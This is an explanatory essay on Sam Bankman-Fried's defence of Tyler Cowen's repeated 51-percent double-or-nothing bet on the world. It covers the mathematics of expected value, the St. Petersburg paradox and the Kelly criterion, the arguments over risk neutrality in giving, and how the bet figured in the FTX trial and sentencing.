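# Sam Bankman-Fried's answer to the double-or-nothing bet on the world, and the debate over risk neutrality and fanaticism

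## The question Cowen asked in January 2022 and the mathematics of the game

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, and Alameda Research, a crypto trading firm. Until FTX collapsed in November 2022, he was also one of the best-known donors in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. He said he planned to make a great deal of money and give most of it away. In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him for a podcast and asked him about a hypothetical bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 percent chance of making everything disappear, which he could play again and again. Bankman-Fried defended the bet. After FTX collapsed, critics, witnesses and a judge used the bet to explain his conduct, and philosophers still disagree about whether he was wrong to defend it.

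The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one in ten chance of winning $50 has an expected value of $5. A risk-neutral person ranks options by expected value alone, with no extra weight on avoiding bad outcomes, and so would value the ticket and $5 in cash equally. Cowen's questions also used the word "Benthamite", after the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, for the utilitarian view that the best action is the one that produces the most total happiness, whoever enjoys it. Someone can hold this view without being risk-neutral, and prefer a safe total of happiness to a risky one with a slightly higher expected value.

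### The exchange

Cowen and Bankman-Fried recorded their conversation on 6 January 2022, and Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler, released it on 9 March. In the official transcript, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the bet comes at the end of a series of questions about how far Bankman-Fried would follow utilitarianism. He agreed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite. Cowen then asked why anyone should spend much on life extension if it costs less to bring new people into the world than to prolong existing lives. Bankman-Fried said this was exactly why life extension research did not much appeal to him. He was unsure whether birth subsidies should come first, partly because a birth takes some 25 years to have much effect on the world. He had no objection in principle to eating contented Swiss cows, though he was a vegan and found it easier to eat no meat than to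 research each animal's life. Before Cowen asked about risk, Bankman-Fried had therefore accepted odd conclusions readily and hedged mainly about the facts.

Cowen next asked whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare. "Yes, that I feel very strongly about," Bankman-Fried answered. This was his most emphatic statement in the exchange, and it was about the general principle, since Cowen had not yet mentioned the game. It was also only about welfare. He had separate arguments about whether to be risk-neutral about money.

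Cowen then described the game and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it, and whether he would keep on playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first asked whether the two Earths would be in "noninteracting universes". If they shared a universe, he said, people from the first Earth might have colonized the second one eventually anyway, so a copy would not double the value. This matters because the calculation depends on a win being worth twice the stake, and twice as many planets might not be worth twice as much. *Flipping Out*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bankman-Fried got this bet right, even though his attitude to risk was reckless. It avoids the difficulty by having the winner receive slightly more than double everything the player values.

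Cowen told Bankman-Fried to hold all that constant. Bankman-Fried asked how anyone would know that this was really the deal on offer, but he set the doubt aside and agreed to "take the pure hypothetical". Cowen replied that Bankman-Fried would then keep on playing, and asked what the chance was that anything would be left. "Don't I just St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence?" he said, referring to an eighteenth-century puzzle about a coin game whose expected payoff is infinite. Bankman-Fried answered that this wouldn't necessarily happen, and that the paradox might lead to "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

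Bankman-Fried did not say in his answer that he would play the game, or that he would keep playing. It is fair to infer that he would, because he had just endorsed risk neutrality, which favors playing each round, he did not dispute Cowen's "then you keep on playing", and he named no point at which he would stop. In the podcast's 2022 retrospective, recorded that December, Cowen recalled asking about double or nothing and getting the reply "Yes, I feel strongly about this", but Bankman-Fried's emphatic yes had been to the principle of risk neutrality, not the game. Cowen said he had asked because he thought it absurd that FTX could become the exchange for everything, and he expected Bankman-Fried to handle questions about risk tolerance badly. He thought the answer was wrong, but immediate and "in some screwy way, internally consistent".

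After the game, Cowen asked whether utilitarianism had any implications that Bankman-Fried could not accept. He would not name one, but said he did not know the right framework for dealing with infinity. The mathematics works nicely, he said, while all the numbers are finite. Once infinite happiness is possible, one has to compare infinities of different sizes, and ordinary addition no longer works. He knew of nobody who had thought about this and felt good about where they ended up, and Cowen replied that the philosopher Derek Parfit had once told him much the same. Bankman-Fried did not think this justified ignoring the subject, which he called "a relevant unknown". He did not connect it with the bet he had just discussed, although that bet runs into trouble even when every prize is finite.

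### The arithmetic

One round has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02 Earths, against 1 Earth for declining, so a risk-neutral player plays. Each round stakes everything won so far, so the same reasoning applies every time. A player who holds 1,024 Earths, for example, chooses between keeping them and a gamble with an expected value of about 1,044. A player who plans to stop after *n* rounds has a 0.51ⁿ chance of ending with 2ⁿ Earths and otherwise ends with nothing, which gives an expected value of 0.51ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1.02ⁿ Earths.

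| Rounds planned | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Expected value in Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 26% | 4 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 35 | about 6 in 100 billion | about 34 billion | 2.00 |
| 100 | about 6 in 10³⁰ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.2 |

The expected value takes 35 rounds to double, while a player who never stops voluntarily lasts about two rounds on average, counting the losing round. After a hundred rounds the expected value is 7.2 Earths, but a player should not expect to see that result. Every outcome but one leaves nothing, so all of the expected value comes from the case in which the player wins every round and there are more than 10³⁰ Earths. That case is so improbable that no one would plan around it in ordinary life.

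Bankman-Fried's "not necessarily" was a correct answer to Cowen for any fixed number of rounds, because there is always some chance of the enormously valuable existence. But if "keep on playing" means never stopping, Cowen was right. The chance of surviving every round shrinks toward zero, so the player eventually loses with probability one, having never stopped to keep the winnings. The exchange went by too fast for either of them to say which he meant.

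### No best place to stop

Suppose a risk-neutral player tries to decide in advance how many rounds to play. Ten rounds have an expected value of 1.22 Earths, and eleven have an expected value of 1.24. Each additional round raises the expected value by 2 percent, so no finite number is best. But a plan never to stop has an expected value of exactly zero, which makes it worse than any finite plan, including refusing to play.

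Playing forever ranks last by expected value, so risk neutrality does not recommend it. But a player who decides one round at a time will carry out that plan if she always follows expected value, because it favors another round each time. Committing beforehand to stop after twenty rounds would make her ruin very probable rather than certain, but she would have no reason to prefer twenty rounds to twenty-one.

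Cowen's game falls outside the usual assumptions of optimal stopping theory, the mathematics of deciding when to stop. Thomas Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* sets up such problems with a reward for stopping at each stage and another for never stopping, and assumes that no reward exceeds some random quantity with a finite expected value. Cowen's game has no such bound, because the largest holding a player reaches before losing has an infinite expected value. In one of Ferguson's exercises, by contrast, a burglar adds to his fortune with each burglary until the police catch him and he loses everything. With Cowen's odds, a 51 percent chance of getting away each time, he should retire once he owns about 1.04 times his average haul, because each successful job adds the same amount on average but puts a larger fortune at risk. In Cowen's game the possible gain grows in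 proportion to the stake, so continuing always has a higher expected value than stopping.

Bartha, Barker and Hájek's *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) treats this as a general phenomenon. Plausible principles seem to approve each choice in an infinite sequence, but the sequence converges on a final "limit choice" worth far less than the values along the way would suggest. In their main example, Satan's apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve. Each slice is a small pleasure and does no harm on its own, but if she eats infinitely many, she loses Paradise. Eve's case involves no chance, which suggests that Cowen's game lacks a stopping point more because the rounds never run out than because of the odds.

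A player can also leave the stopping point to chance. Suppose that after every win she stops with a probability of 1 percent. Her chance of ending up with anything is then only about 1 percent, but the expected value of her plan is infinite. The expected value of the Earths at stake grows by 2 percent a round, while the chance that she has not yet chosen to stop falls by only 1 percent. She still has no best plan, because stopping with a probability of half a percent also has an infinite expected value, and ordinary arithmetic cannot rank one infinite total above the other. Her random stopping rule makes the game very close to the St. Petersburg game, which Cowen mentioned by name.

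### The St. Petersburg game

That game goes back to a letter of September 1713, printed in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*. Nicolas Bernoulli asked the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort how much a game is worth if a player throws a die until a six comes up and wins one coin if that happens on the first throw, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Montmort replied that the problem was not difficult, but Bernoulli then showed him why it was. If the game is worth *x*, the player has a one in six chance of winning a coin at once and a five in six chance of facing the same game with every prize doubled, so *x* = (1 + 5 × 2*x*)/6. The solution is minus a quarter of a coin, which is absurd. The equation gives this answer because the game's expected value is infinite.

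The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728, and Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli made that version famous in a paper for the St. Petersburg academy in 1738. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, doubling each time. Every possible outcome adds half a ducat to Paul's expected value (½ × 1, then ¼ × 2, then ⅛ × 4), and there is no limit to the number of tosses, so his expected value is infinite. Yet Bernoulli reported that any reasonable man would happily sell his place for twenty ducats.

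Paul decides only once, whether to pay the entry price, and he cannot lose more than that. Heads ends his game and always pays him something. In Cowen's game the player decides again before each round, and a losing round ends the game and takes everything. Paul's game has infinite expected value before the first toss, while in Cowen's game every plan with a fixed number of rounds has a finite expected value, and the problem arises from repeating the bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes an argument by Alan Hájek and Harris Nover that illustrates the difference. They imagine calling off the coin game after ten, eleven or twelve tosses. With prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on, these shortened games are worth $10, $11 and $12. Since the full game must be worth more than any shortened one, Hájek and Nover conclude that it is worth any finite price.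 The same reasoning fails for Cowen's game because, although its finite plans also rise in value without limit, a player who never stops is certain to lose everything.

Philosophers are still working out how to assign usable numbers to infinite expected values. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) points out that on the standard treatment, a St. Petersburg gamble and a one-half chance of the same gamble have the same expected value. Ord proposes using the hyperreals, an extension of the ordinary numbers that contains infinities of many sizes, so that a one-half chance is worth half as much. He does not offer this as a solution to problems with an infinite succession of choices, which is what causes the trouble in Cowen's game.

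The eighteenth-century correspondents proposed their own remedies. Nicolas Bernoulli wanted to count very small probabilities as zero, but admitted he could not say where to draw the line. In Cowen's game, this would matter only to someone who evaluates a long plan as a whole, because a player who decides round by round always faces a 51 percent chance of winning. Cramer wrote that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. If nothing above 2²⁴ coins (about 17 million) adds any further pleasure, the coin game is worth only 13 coins. Daniel Bernoulli let each extra ducat count for less the richer its owner already is, which makes the game worth about four ducats to a man who owns a hundred. By the same reasoning, he judged that anyone who risks his entire fortune "acts like a simpleton", however large the possible gain.

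Bernoulli's argument doesn't settle Cowen's game, because it rests on a fact about money, that a rich man gets less out of another ducat than a poor man does. Modern versions of the puzzle get around this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, by making the prizes large enough to compensate for the declining usefulness of money, or by stating them directly in units of value to the player. Cowen's stakes did not lose value as they grew, at least for a Benthamite, who counts the happiness of people on a second Earth as much as that of people on the first. Bankman-Fried's question about noninteracting universes had made sure of this, so he could have accepted Bernoulli's point about money and still taken the bet.

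## Bankman-Fried's case for risking money meant for charity, 2020 to 2022

Bankman-Fried agreed with Bernoulli about money that people spend on themselves. He thought charity was different, and from December 2020 he argued in public that a donor should accept gambles that would be foolish for anyone else. His argument was about dollars, whereas Cowen's question was about welfare itself. If each extra dollar does less good than the last, a donor who is risk-neutral about welfare may still refuse to stake her fortune on a fair coin toss, because her second billion would do less good than her first. To justify risk neutrality about money, Bankman-Fried therefore also had to assume that the utility of money is linear, meaning that each extra dollar does as much good as the last.

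### Why a donor might gamble

He made the argument most fully in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on how to do good with their careers. They recorded it in February 2022, and 80,000 Hours published it that April as *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (2022). Bankman-Fried said that doing good has no decreasing returns, because "more good is more good". He was less sure that this was true of money, but fighting a single tropical disease can take a billion dollars a year, and he guessed that donors could spend at least $100 billion in all before they risked running out of good uses for it. He concluded that donors should take risks for a chance at very large gains. Wiblin gave the example of staking $10 billion on an equal chance of $20 billion or nothing. He said this would be madness for someone who wanted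 the money for himself but "not so crazy" for an altruist, and Bankman-Fried completely agreed.

Effective altruists had argued this way before. *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022), a critical blog post, quotes an 80,000 Hours article's argument that helping ten people is roughly ten times as good as helping one, so high-risk, high-reward options can make more sense for someone who wants to do good. Bankman-Fried went further in a talk to effective altruists at Stanford, which Vipul Naik transcribed in *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*. He told the students that if they thought their plan to earn money for donations had more than a 30 percent chance of hitting its target, they were almost certainly not being ambitious enough. They should probably be on a path where the median amount they end up donating is "zero or very close to it". A few people earn vastly more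 than everyone else, so most of the expected donations come from them, and he saw no special virtue in guaranteeing at least some impact. By 2022, he did not think his own median was anywhere near zero. He told 80,000 Hours that he had less than a 10 percent chance of ultimately giving away under $1 billion, and about an even chance of giving away more than $50 billion.

His main example in the interview was FTX. Alameda was already making money when he thought of starting an exchange, and he gave the exchange a 20 percent chance of any success, which made him the most optimistic person at the company. He went ahead because the largest exchanges made a few billion dollars a year, and a fifth of that was still a lot. Sarah Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, replies that this example has nothing to do with risk neutrality. Fewer than one startup in a thousand gets that big,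 she writes, so even a cautious, self-interested founder would gladly take a 20 percent chance.

### The Twitter thread and Ellison's blog

Bankman-Fried discussed bets that are a better test of his view in a Twitter thread on 10 December 2020, which the LessWrong post *on kelly and altruism* quotes at length. The thread is about the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing what share of one's wealth to bet so that it grows fastest in the long run. He imagined having $100,000 and being offered a one-off bet with a 10 percent chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly stake is about $10,000, but he said he would bet more like $50,000. His utility was "closer to linear" than logarithmic, he said, because he would be giving the money away and the world's problems would take trillions of dollars to fix. He wrote that maximizing the expected logarithm of *W* + $1 trillion, where *W* is his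 own wealth, is almost the same as maximizing expected *W*, as long as *W* is much less than $1 trillion.

He kept back the other $50,000 because a bettor who loses everything can never bet again, and he might need some money to do good later. A person with strictly linear utility would have staked it all, so his position in the thread was milder than the label suggests, though still far from normal. In *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle*, the investment managers Haghani and White (2022) consider an investment with a 1 percent chance of paying 10,000 times the stake and a 99 percent chance of paying nothing. They think most affluent people would put in 0.1 to 1 percent of their wealth. The Kelly stake is about 1 percent, at the top of that range, and someone who maximized expected wealth would put in everything.

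Caroline Ellison, who worked at Alameda and later ran it, expressed no such reservation on her Tumblr blog in February 2021. She asked whether it was infinitely good to flip double-or-nothing coins forever and answered "sort of", since the gain has no limit and the loss can't exceed one's net worth. Most people refuse, she wrote, because their utility is more like the logarithm of their wealth and they really don't want to lose all their money. She called such people lame and not effective altruists, and added that "this blog endorses double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage". Her tone was joking, and she did not give the odds, which matter because even a person with linear utility would have no reason to flip a fair coin.

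### How the Kelly criterion works

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the rule in 1956. Suppose a bettor wins an even-money bet with probability *p* and stakes the same fraction *f* of her wealth every round. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + *f*, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many rounds she wins a fraction of them close to *p*, so the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by this much per round:

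*g*(*f*) = *p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*)

The derivative, *p*/(1 + *f*) − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), equals zero at the best stake, so *p*(1 − *f*) = (1 − *p*)(1 + *f*), which simplifies to *f* = 2*p* − 1. *The Kelly Criterion*, a tutorial on a Stanford website, gives the example of a player who starts with $100 and bets on 300 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. If she bets $1 on heads each time, she can expect to make $60. If she follows Kelly and stakes 20 percent of her wealth each time, she will typically finish with about $42,000.

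In Cowen's game, where the chance of winning is 51 percent, she should stake 2 percent of her wealth each round. Her wealth then grows by about 0.02 percent a round and doubles in about 3,500 rounds. The figures for a bettor who starts with $1 and plays 1,000 rounds show that staking more raises her expected wealth but worsens her typical result.

| Share of wealth staked each round | Median final wealth | Expected final wealth |
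|---|---|---|
| 2% (Kelly) | $1.22 | $1.49 |
| 4% | $1.00 | $2.22 |
| 10% | $0.05 | $7.37 |
| 100% | $0 | about $400 million |

The bettor who stakes 10 percent usually loses nearly all her money, although every bet is in her favor. The one who stakes everything goes broke at her first loss, like the player in Cowen's game.

The same formula applies to a single bet if the bettor has logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her. With wealth *W*, her expected utility is *p* ln(*W*(1 + *f*)) + (1 − *p*) ln(*W*(1 − *f*)), which equals ln *W* + *g*(*f*). She therefore chooses the Kelly stake even if she will never bet again. With linear utility, she instead maximizes her expected wealth, *W*(1 + (2*p* − 1)*f*). If *p* is greater than 1/2, that rises with *f*, so she stakes everything. She does the same in every round of a repeated bet, because the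 same reasoning applies to each.

Bankman-Fried wrote in the thread that the Kelly rule assumes logarithmic utility. Constantin argues that he misunderstood the rule, because it follows from repeatedly betting a share of one's wealth, whatever one's utility function. In the long run, a Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than someone who always stakes a different share. She concludes that the rule is right for anyone who wants long-run wealth and does not care about extremely unlikely outcomes. She goes too far when she says that staking everything pays off only in scenarios with zero probability. As one of her readers pointed out, such scenarios would add nothing to the expected value. The all-in bettor's expected wealth comes, as in Cowen's game, from the tiny but nonzero chance of having won every round so far.

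Another LessWrong post, *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, attributes the problem to the utility function and argues that anyone who dislikes the results of maximizing expected money over many bets should not maximize it in a single bet either. Both sides still agree on the mathematics, which supports Bankman-Fried's inference that a person whose utility is linear should bet more than the Kelly criterion recommends. Constantin grants that if $2 billion does exactly twice as much good as $1 billion, a donor has no reason to prefer a sure $1 billion to a fair coin flip for $2 billion or nothing, but she denies the premise.

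### Whether the next billion does as much good as the last

Constantin writes that doubling a donation of a few thousand dollars for mosquito nets may well do twice as much good, because it buys twice as many nets. But no organization can take a billion dollars and simply do more of the same. An organization's first hire matters more than its hundredth, and a donor with more to give has to move on to weaker projects. Bankman-Fried's foundation, the FTX Future Fund, supported many small, new organizations, which could not have absorbed unlimited money. His estimate of $100 billion does not answer this objection, because the good done per dollar can fall a lot before good uses run out.

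Most of the later argument was about an example in Wiblin's description of the interview for 80,000 Hours. He called it "totally rational" to give up a sure $1 billion to donate for a 10 percent chance of $15 billion, a gamble with an expected value of $1.5 billion. After FTX collapsed, Matt Yglesias attacked this reasoning in Slow Boring's *Some thoughts on the FTX collapse*, though he thought it worked for millions of dollars. If a hundred donors to global health each choose a 10 percent chance of $15 million over a sure $1 million, together they can expect to give $150 million instead of $100 million. With billions, he wrote, returns to grantmaking and political advocacy clearly diminish. Wiblin (2022), in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, agreed with Yglesias and said that "totally rational" was somewhere between an oversimplification and an error.

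How much this matters depends on how much money a cause already has. Suppose the good done rises with the logarithm of a cause's total funding. This is a simplification, but Wiblin says 80,000 Hours' framework for comparing problems implies it if the problem's tractability is held fixed. If other donors have given $30 billion, the sure billion adds ln(31/30), or 0.033, and the gamble adds 0.1 × ln(45/30), or 0.041, so the donor should gamble. If they have given only $5 billion, the sure billion adds ln(6/5), or 0.182, and the gamble adds 0.1 × ln(20/5), or 0.139, so she should take the sure money. The two options are equally good at about $11.5 billion. In each case she is risk-neutral about value, because she chooses the option with the most expected good.

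Wiblin estimated that $15 billion would more than double, and perhaps even quintuple, the funding of the neglected causes Bankman-Fried cared about most. That implies existing funding of between $4 billion and $15 billion, a range that includes the break-even point. Wiblin leaned toward the sure billion but thought one could make a case for either. A commenter named Misha argued for the gamble. He said that turning it down makes sense only if an extra $15 billion would cut the good done by the marginal dollar to about a third, and he doubted that it would. His reasons were that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had not changed its standard for global health grants much when its own funds changed substantially, and that AI companies might one day need tens of billions. He also suggested buying a big stake in the chipmaker TSMC. Wiblin replied that a controlling stake would tie up more than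 $200 billion, around a hundred times what anyone had spent on AI alignment.

Bankman-Fried's formula in the thread uses the same logarithm, with $1 trillion as the money already there. *On kelly and altruism* objects to that number, arguing that the bet should depend on the donor's share of the money going to the cause, whatever the size of the problem. A donor who holds 1 percent of a cause's funds should stake all of it on a double-or-nothing bet if the chance of winning is above 50.25 percent. At 51 percent, staking everything beats staking nothing only for donors with less than about 4 percent of the total. A listener to the 80,000 Hours interview put Bankman-Fried's wealth at perhaps a third of all the money committed to effective altruism, which a 2021 estimate had placed at $46 billion. If a donor with a third of a cause's funds doubles his money, the total grows by a third, and if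 he loses, it shrinks by a third. Under the logarithm, the loss counts for more than the gain, so he would need a 58.5 percent chance of winning to justify staking everything.

The trillion is harder to defend for the causes Bankman-Fried cared about most than for a field like global health, where governments and many other donors also pay. He told 80,000 Hours that his foundation focused mostly on longtermist causes, meaning those that aim to improve the far future, and few other donors funded these.

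Small donors have to be careful too, because the argument assumes that their bets are independent. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, describes a coin that adds 50 percent to a stake or takes away 40 percent. A person who keeps betting everything loses 10 percent for each pair of one win and one loss, while a large crowd whose members each toss their own coin once and pool the results gains about 5 percent. If they all bet on the same toss, the crowd is no safer than one person. Wiblin notes that philanthropists mostly take risks by investing in businesses, which tend to fail together in a recession, just when other donors have less to give.

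### What a donor's ruin does to other people

In all these calculations, the worst outcome is that the donor gives nothing. Ellison likewise assumed that a gambler can lose no more than her net worth. But a large donor's grantees hire staff and start projects because they expect more money. Yglesias imagines a "Probability Fairy" who offers Bankman-Fried double or nothing on all his money at odds barely better than even. If he lost, everything he funded would have to shut down without warning, and Yglesias thinks this would do much more harm than doubling the money would do good. People are also reluctant to join projects that might vanish, so the gamble does some harm even if the donor wins. Wiblin agreed that a donor who stakes an existing endowment can end up doing far worse than nothing. Naik noticed a similar gap in an 80,000 Hours article that urged readers to be more ambitious. It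 advised them to have a backup plan for themselves, but did not mention the customers, employees and charities who might depend on them.

The subject had come up in the interview in relation to another funder, the MacArthur Foundation, which was cutting its grants for nuclear security. Wiblin worried that organizations and careers that relied on the money would fall apart. Bankman-Fried said Wiblin was absolutely right, and that this was a reason to provide bridge funding. Wiblin later regretted not asking whether Bankman-Fried's own risks could do more harm than good.

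## The bet after FTX's collapse, 2022 to 2026

FTX collapsed ten months after Bankman-Fried's conversation with Cowen. On 2 November 2022 a leaked Alameda balance sheet appeared online, and over the next few days customers rushed to withdraw their money. On 7 November Bankman-Fried tweeted "FTX is fine. Assets are fine". The day before, he had written in an internal document that FTX could pay out only about a third of what clients still held, according to the prosecutors Williams, Kudla and colleagues (2024) in *The Government's Sentencing Memorandum*. FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

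The money was missing because Alameda had spent it. FTX had told customers to send deposits to bank accounts Alameda controlled. On Bankman-Fried's orders, his co-founder Gary Wang had also changed FTX's code so that Alameda's account could fall below zero, and Alameda eventually had a credit line of $65 billion. FTX's terms of service said that customers' assets did not belong to the exchange and could not be loaned to it. Alameda used the deposits for venture investments, property in the Bahamas, political donations and repayments to its own lenders. Prosecutors said customers lost more than $8 billion and investors lost $1.7 billion.

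A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on 2 November 2023 of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison on 28 March 2024. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit affirmed the judgment on 12 June 2026. AP (2026) reported that the court called the government's evidence "robust", and ABI's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026) notes that the court upheld an order to forfeit $11 billion. Bankman-Fried had applied for a presidential pardon a few days before the ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026).

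On 10 September 2026, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take his case. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, he asked whether prosecutors in this kind of fraud case may present evidence of the victims' losses, and whether the "crushing fine" is constitutional. Neither question concerns his views on risk. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) reports that the government's response was due on 16 November and that, as of 23 October, the Court had set no date for deciding whether to hear the case.

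### Ellison's testimony

The bet came up at the trial on 10 October 2023, when Ellison began testifying for the prosecution. She had pleaded guilty the previous December. One of the first questions, according to the transcript in the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Caroline Ellison — Direct (Part 1)*, was whether she had committed crimes at Alameda. She said that she had, and that "Sam and I and others" had committed them together.

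In the passage of the transcript that Williams and colleagues quote, she said Bankman-Fried had talked about being willing to take large coin flips, such as one that would lose him $10 million on tails and win him slightly more than $10 million on heads. She said he also brought this up when discussing what was good for the world, saying he "would be happy to flip a coin" that would destroy the world on tails, as long as heads would make it "like more than twice as good".

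Ellison was a cooperating witness who hoped for a lighter sentence, so she had a reason to help the prosecution. But her testimony about the coin fits what Bankman-Fried had told Cowen in public. Though he never told Cowen that he would play, according to Ellison he said in private that he would, at least once. She did not describe him as willing to keep flipping, the part of Cowen's game that makes ruin certain.

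The $10 million flip is much weaker evidence of an unusual attitude to risk. Suppose heads pays $10.1 million, tails loses $10 million, and the person betting has logarithmic utility. She should accept if (*W* + 10.1)(*W* − 10) is greater than *W*², where *W* is her wealth in millions of dollars, which holds when she has more than $1.01 billion. A cautious billionaire could therefore take the flip without being close to risk-neutral. Nobody with logarithmic utility would take the bet on the world, because one of its outcomes leaves nothing.

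White reports in *The FTX trial, day five* that Ellison also said she worried about Alameda's habit of borrowing money that lenders could recall at any moment and investing it in young companies whose shares would be hard to sell. She said Bankman-Fried was more willing than most people to take such risks if he thought they had "positive EV", meaning positive expected value. She described one such decision from the fall of 2021, when he asked her what would happen if Alameda put another $3 billion into venture investments.

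She found that without FTT, the token FTX had issued, and a few related cryptocurrencies, Alameda was already worth minus $2.7 billion. If the market fell and the lenders recalled their loans, Alameda could repay them only by taking billions of dollars from FTX's customers. New investments would make it "much less likely or almost impossible" for Alameda to repay if all the loans came due at once. She told Bankman-Fried that the investments were too risky, but he said he wanted to make billions of dollars of them anyway. Over the next few months he directed hundreds of millions of dollars into each of several companies, including a crypto miner, an online bank and the AI developer Anthropic.

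The market fell in May 2022, and the lenders recalled nearly all their loans. Alameda repaid them about $6.5 billion, almost 70 percent of it customers' money. Ellison had described this danger to Bankman-Fried in advance. Her testimony about the investments is better evidence of his conduct than her testimony about the coin, because it shows him knowingly risking ruin, partly with other people's money.

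### How the bet changed in the retelling

Cowen, Ellison, the reporters in the courtroom and the judge did not all describe the same bet. Cowen offered a 51 percent chance of a second Earth. Ellison described a coin toss, presumably at even odds, with a prize "more than twice as good" as the present world. Several press accounts dropped the words "more than". The courtroom reporter Inner City Press wrote in a live post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Blast from the past, SBF edition*, that Ellison said a win would make the world "twice as good". FXStreet's *Did Caroline Ellison and SBF cook Alameda's books to save the world* (2023) has the same wording. White gives the prize correctly in a footnote, but her main text mentions only a fifty-fifty chance of destroying the world.

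| Version | Chance of winning | World after a win | Expected value (world today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen's question | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| Ellison, court transcript | 50% | more than 2 | more than 1 |
| Ellison, FXStreet and Inner City Press | 50% | 2 | 1 |

At even odds of exactly doubling the world's value or losing it all, a risk-neutral person is indifferent to flipping the coin. Someone who was *happy* to flip it would have to enjoy risk for its own sake, which risk neutrality does not imply. In the transcript, however, the prize is more than double, so flipping has a higher expected value than doing nothing, and a risk-neutral person would prefer it. A fair coin would need a prize of 2.04 worlds to match the expected value of one round of Cowen's game.

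Ellison's version is in one way more extreme than Cowen's, because she mentioned no minimum margin. If "more than twice" includes 2.0001 times, Bankman-Fried would have accepted an even chance of destroying everything for an expected gain of 0.005 percent. He may not have meant anything so exact, since Ellison was recalling a conversation and her "like" suggests that she was giving the gist. Her version also avoids the worry he raised with Cowen about whether a second Earth would really double the value, because she described the prize as a better world rather than a copy of this one.

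### The coin at the sentencing

Before the sentencing, Bankman-Fried's lawyers wrote to the judge that he was "never motivated by greed" and asked for a fraction of the 40 to 50 years that prosecutors wanted (Fortune, 2024). Prosecutors had objected to this kind of argument during the trial, complaining in a filing that he was presenting his decisions as "motivated by a desire to do good in the world" (Fortune, 2023).

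In their sentencing memorandum, the prosecutors conceded that the criminal law does not punish people for their moral views. But they argued that Bankman-Fried's beliefs about altruism, utilitarianism and expected value made him likely to commit fraud again, because he would think it right whenever his calculations favored it. As evidence they quoted Ellison's account of the coin bet and Bankman-Fried's own Twitter thread of December 2020. They also cited his lawyers' statement that by his own calculations the "expected value of his life" was now negative, and inferred that he would try again.

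The thread is poor evidence for this, since it was about how much of their own money donors should bet, and in his main example Bankman-Fried kept half back. Ellison's testimony is better evidence, because everyone on Earth would bear the loss if the coin came up tails, but it shows only that he would impose an enormous risk on other people in a hypothetical case. The prosecutors had stronger grounds for fearing another fraud, such as his witness tampering while on bail and the notes he wrote after the bankruptcy about launching a new exchange.

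At the sentencing on 28 March, Kaplan described Bankman-Fried as willing to flip a coin over "the continued existence of life on earth", according to Inner City Press. This wording leaves out the prize for winning, so it makes Bankman-Fried sound willing to gamble the world for nothing. Kaplan treated this willingness as a sign of future danger. He said there was a real risk that Bankman-Fried would be in a position to do something very bad again, and that the sentence was partly meant to prevent that for a long time. He also said that what Bankman-Fried regretted was having made a bad bet on the chance of getting caught.

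Cowen's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* reprinted the judge's remark above the 2022 exchange, with almost no commentary beyond the title, in which he jokes about the consequences of saying such things aloud. Kaplan, the federal judge, had included a slightly different version of the podcast's thought experiment among his reasons for the prison sentence. He drew it from Ellison's sworn testimony about private conversations, not from the podcast.

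### Whether risk neutrality explains the fraud

Vipul Naik, who transcribed Bankman-Fried's Stanford talk, was among the first to connect his risk-taking to the advice effective altruists gave one another to be ambitious and accept a high chance of failure. Naik's account explains well why Bankman-Fried took large risks, but not why he took them with customers' deposits, since the same advice led other people to start charities and companies that quietly failed.

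In 2023, Toby Ord judged that Bankman-Fried was a naive utilitarian, someone who decides each case by adding up the consequences he can foresee and breaks ordinary moral rules whenever the total favors it. Most utilitarian philosophers advise against living this way. People who calculate case by case tend to overlook harms that are hard to see, such as the loss of trust, and to make mistakes in their own favor, so a utilitarian will usually do more good by keeping to rules against lying and stealing.

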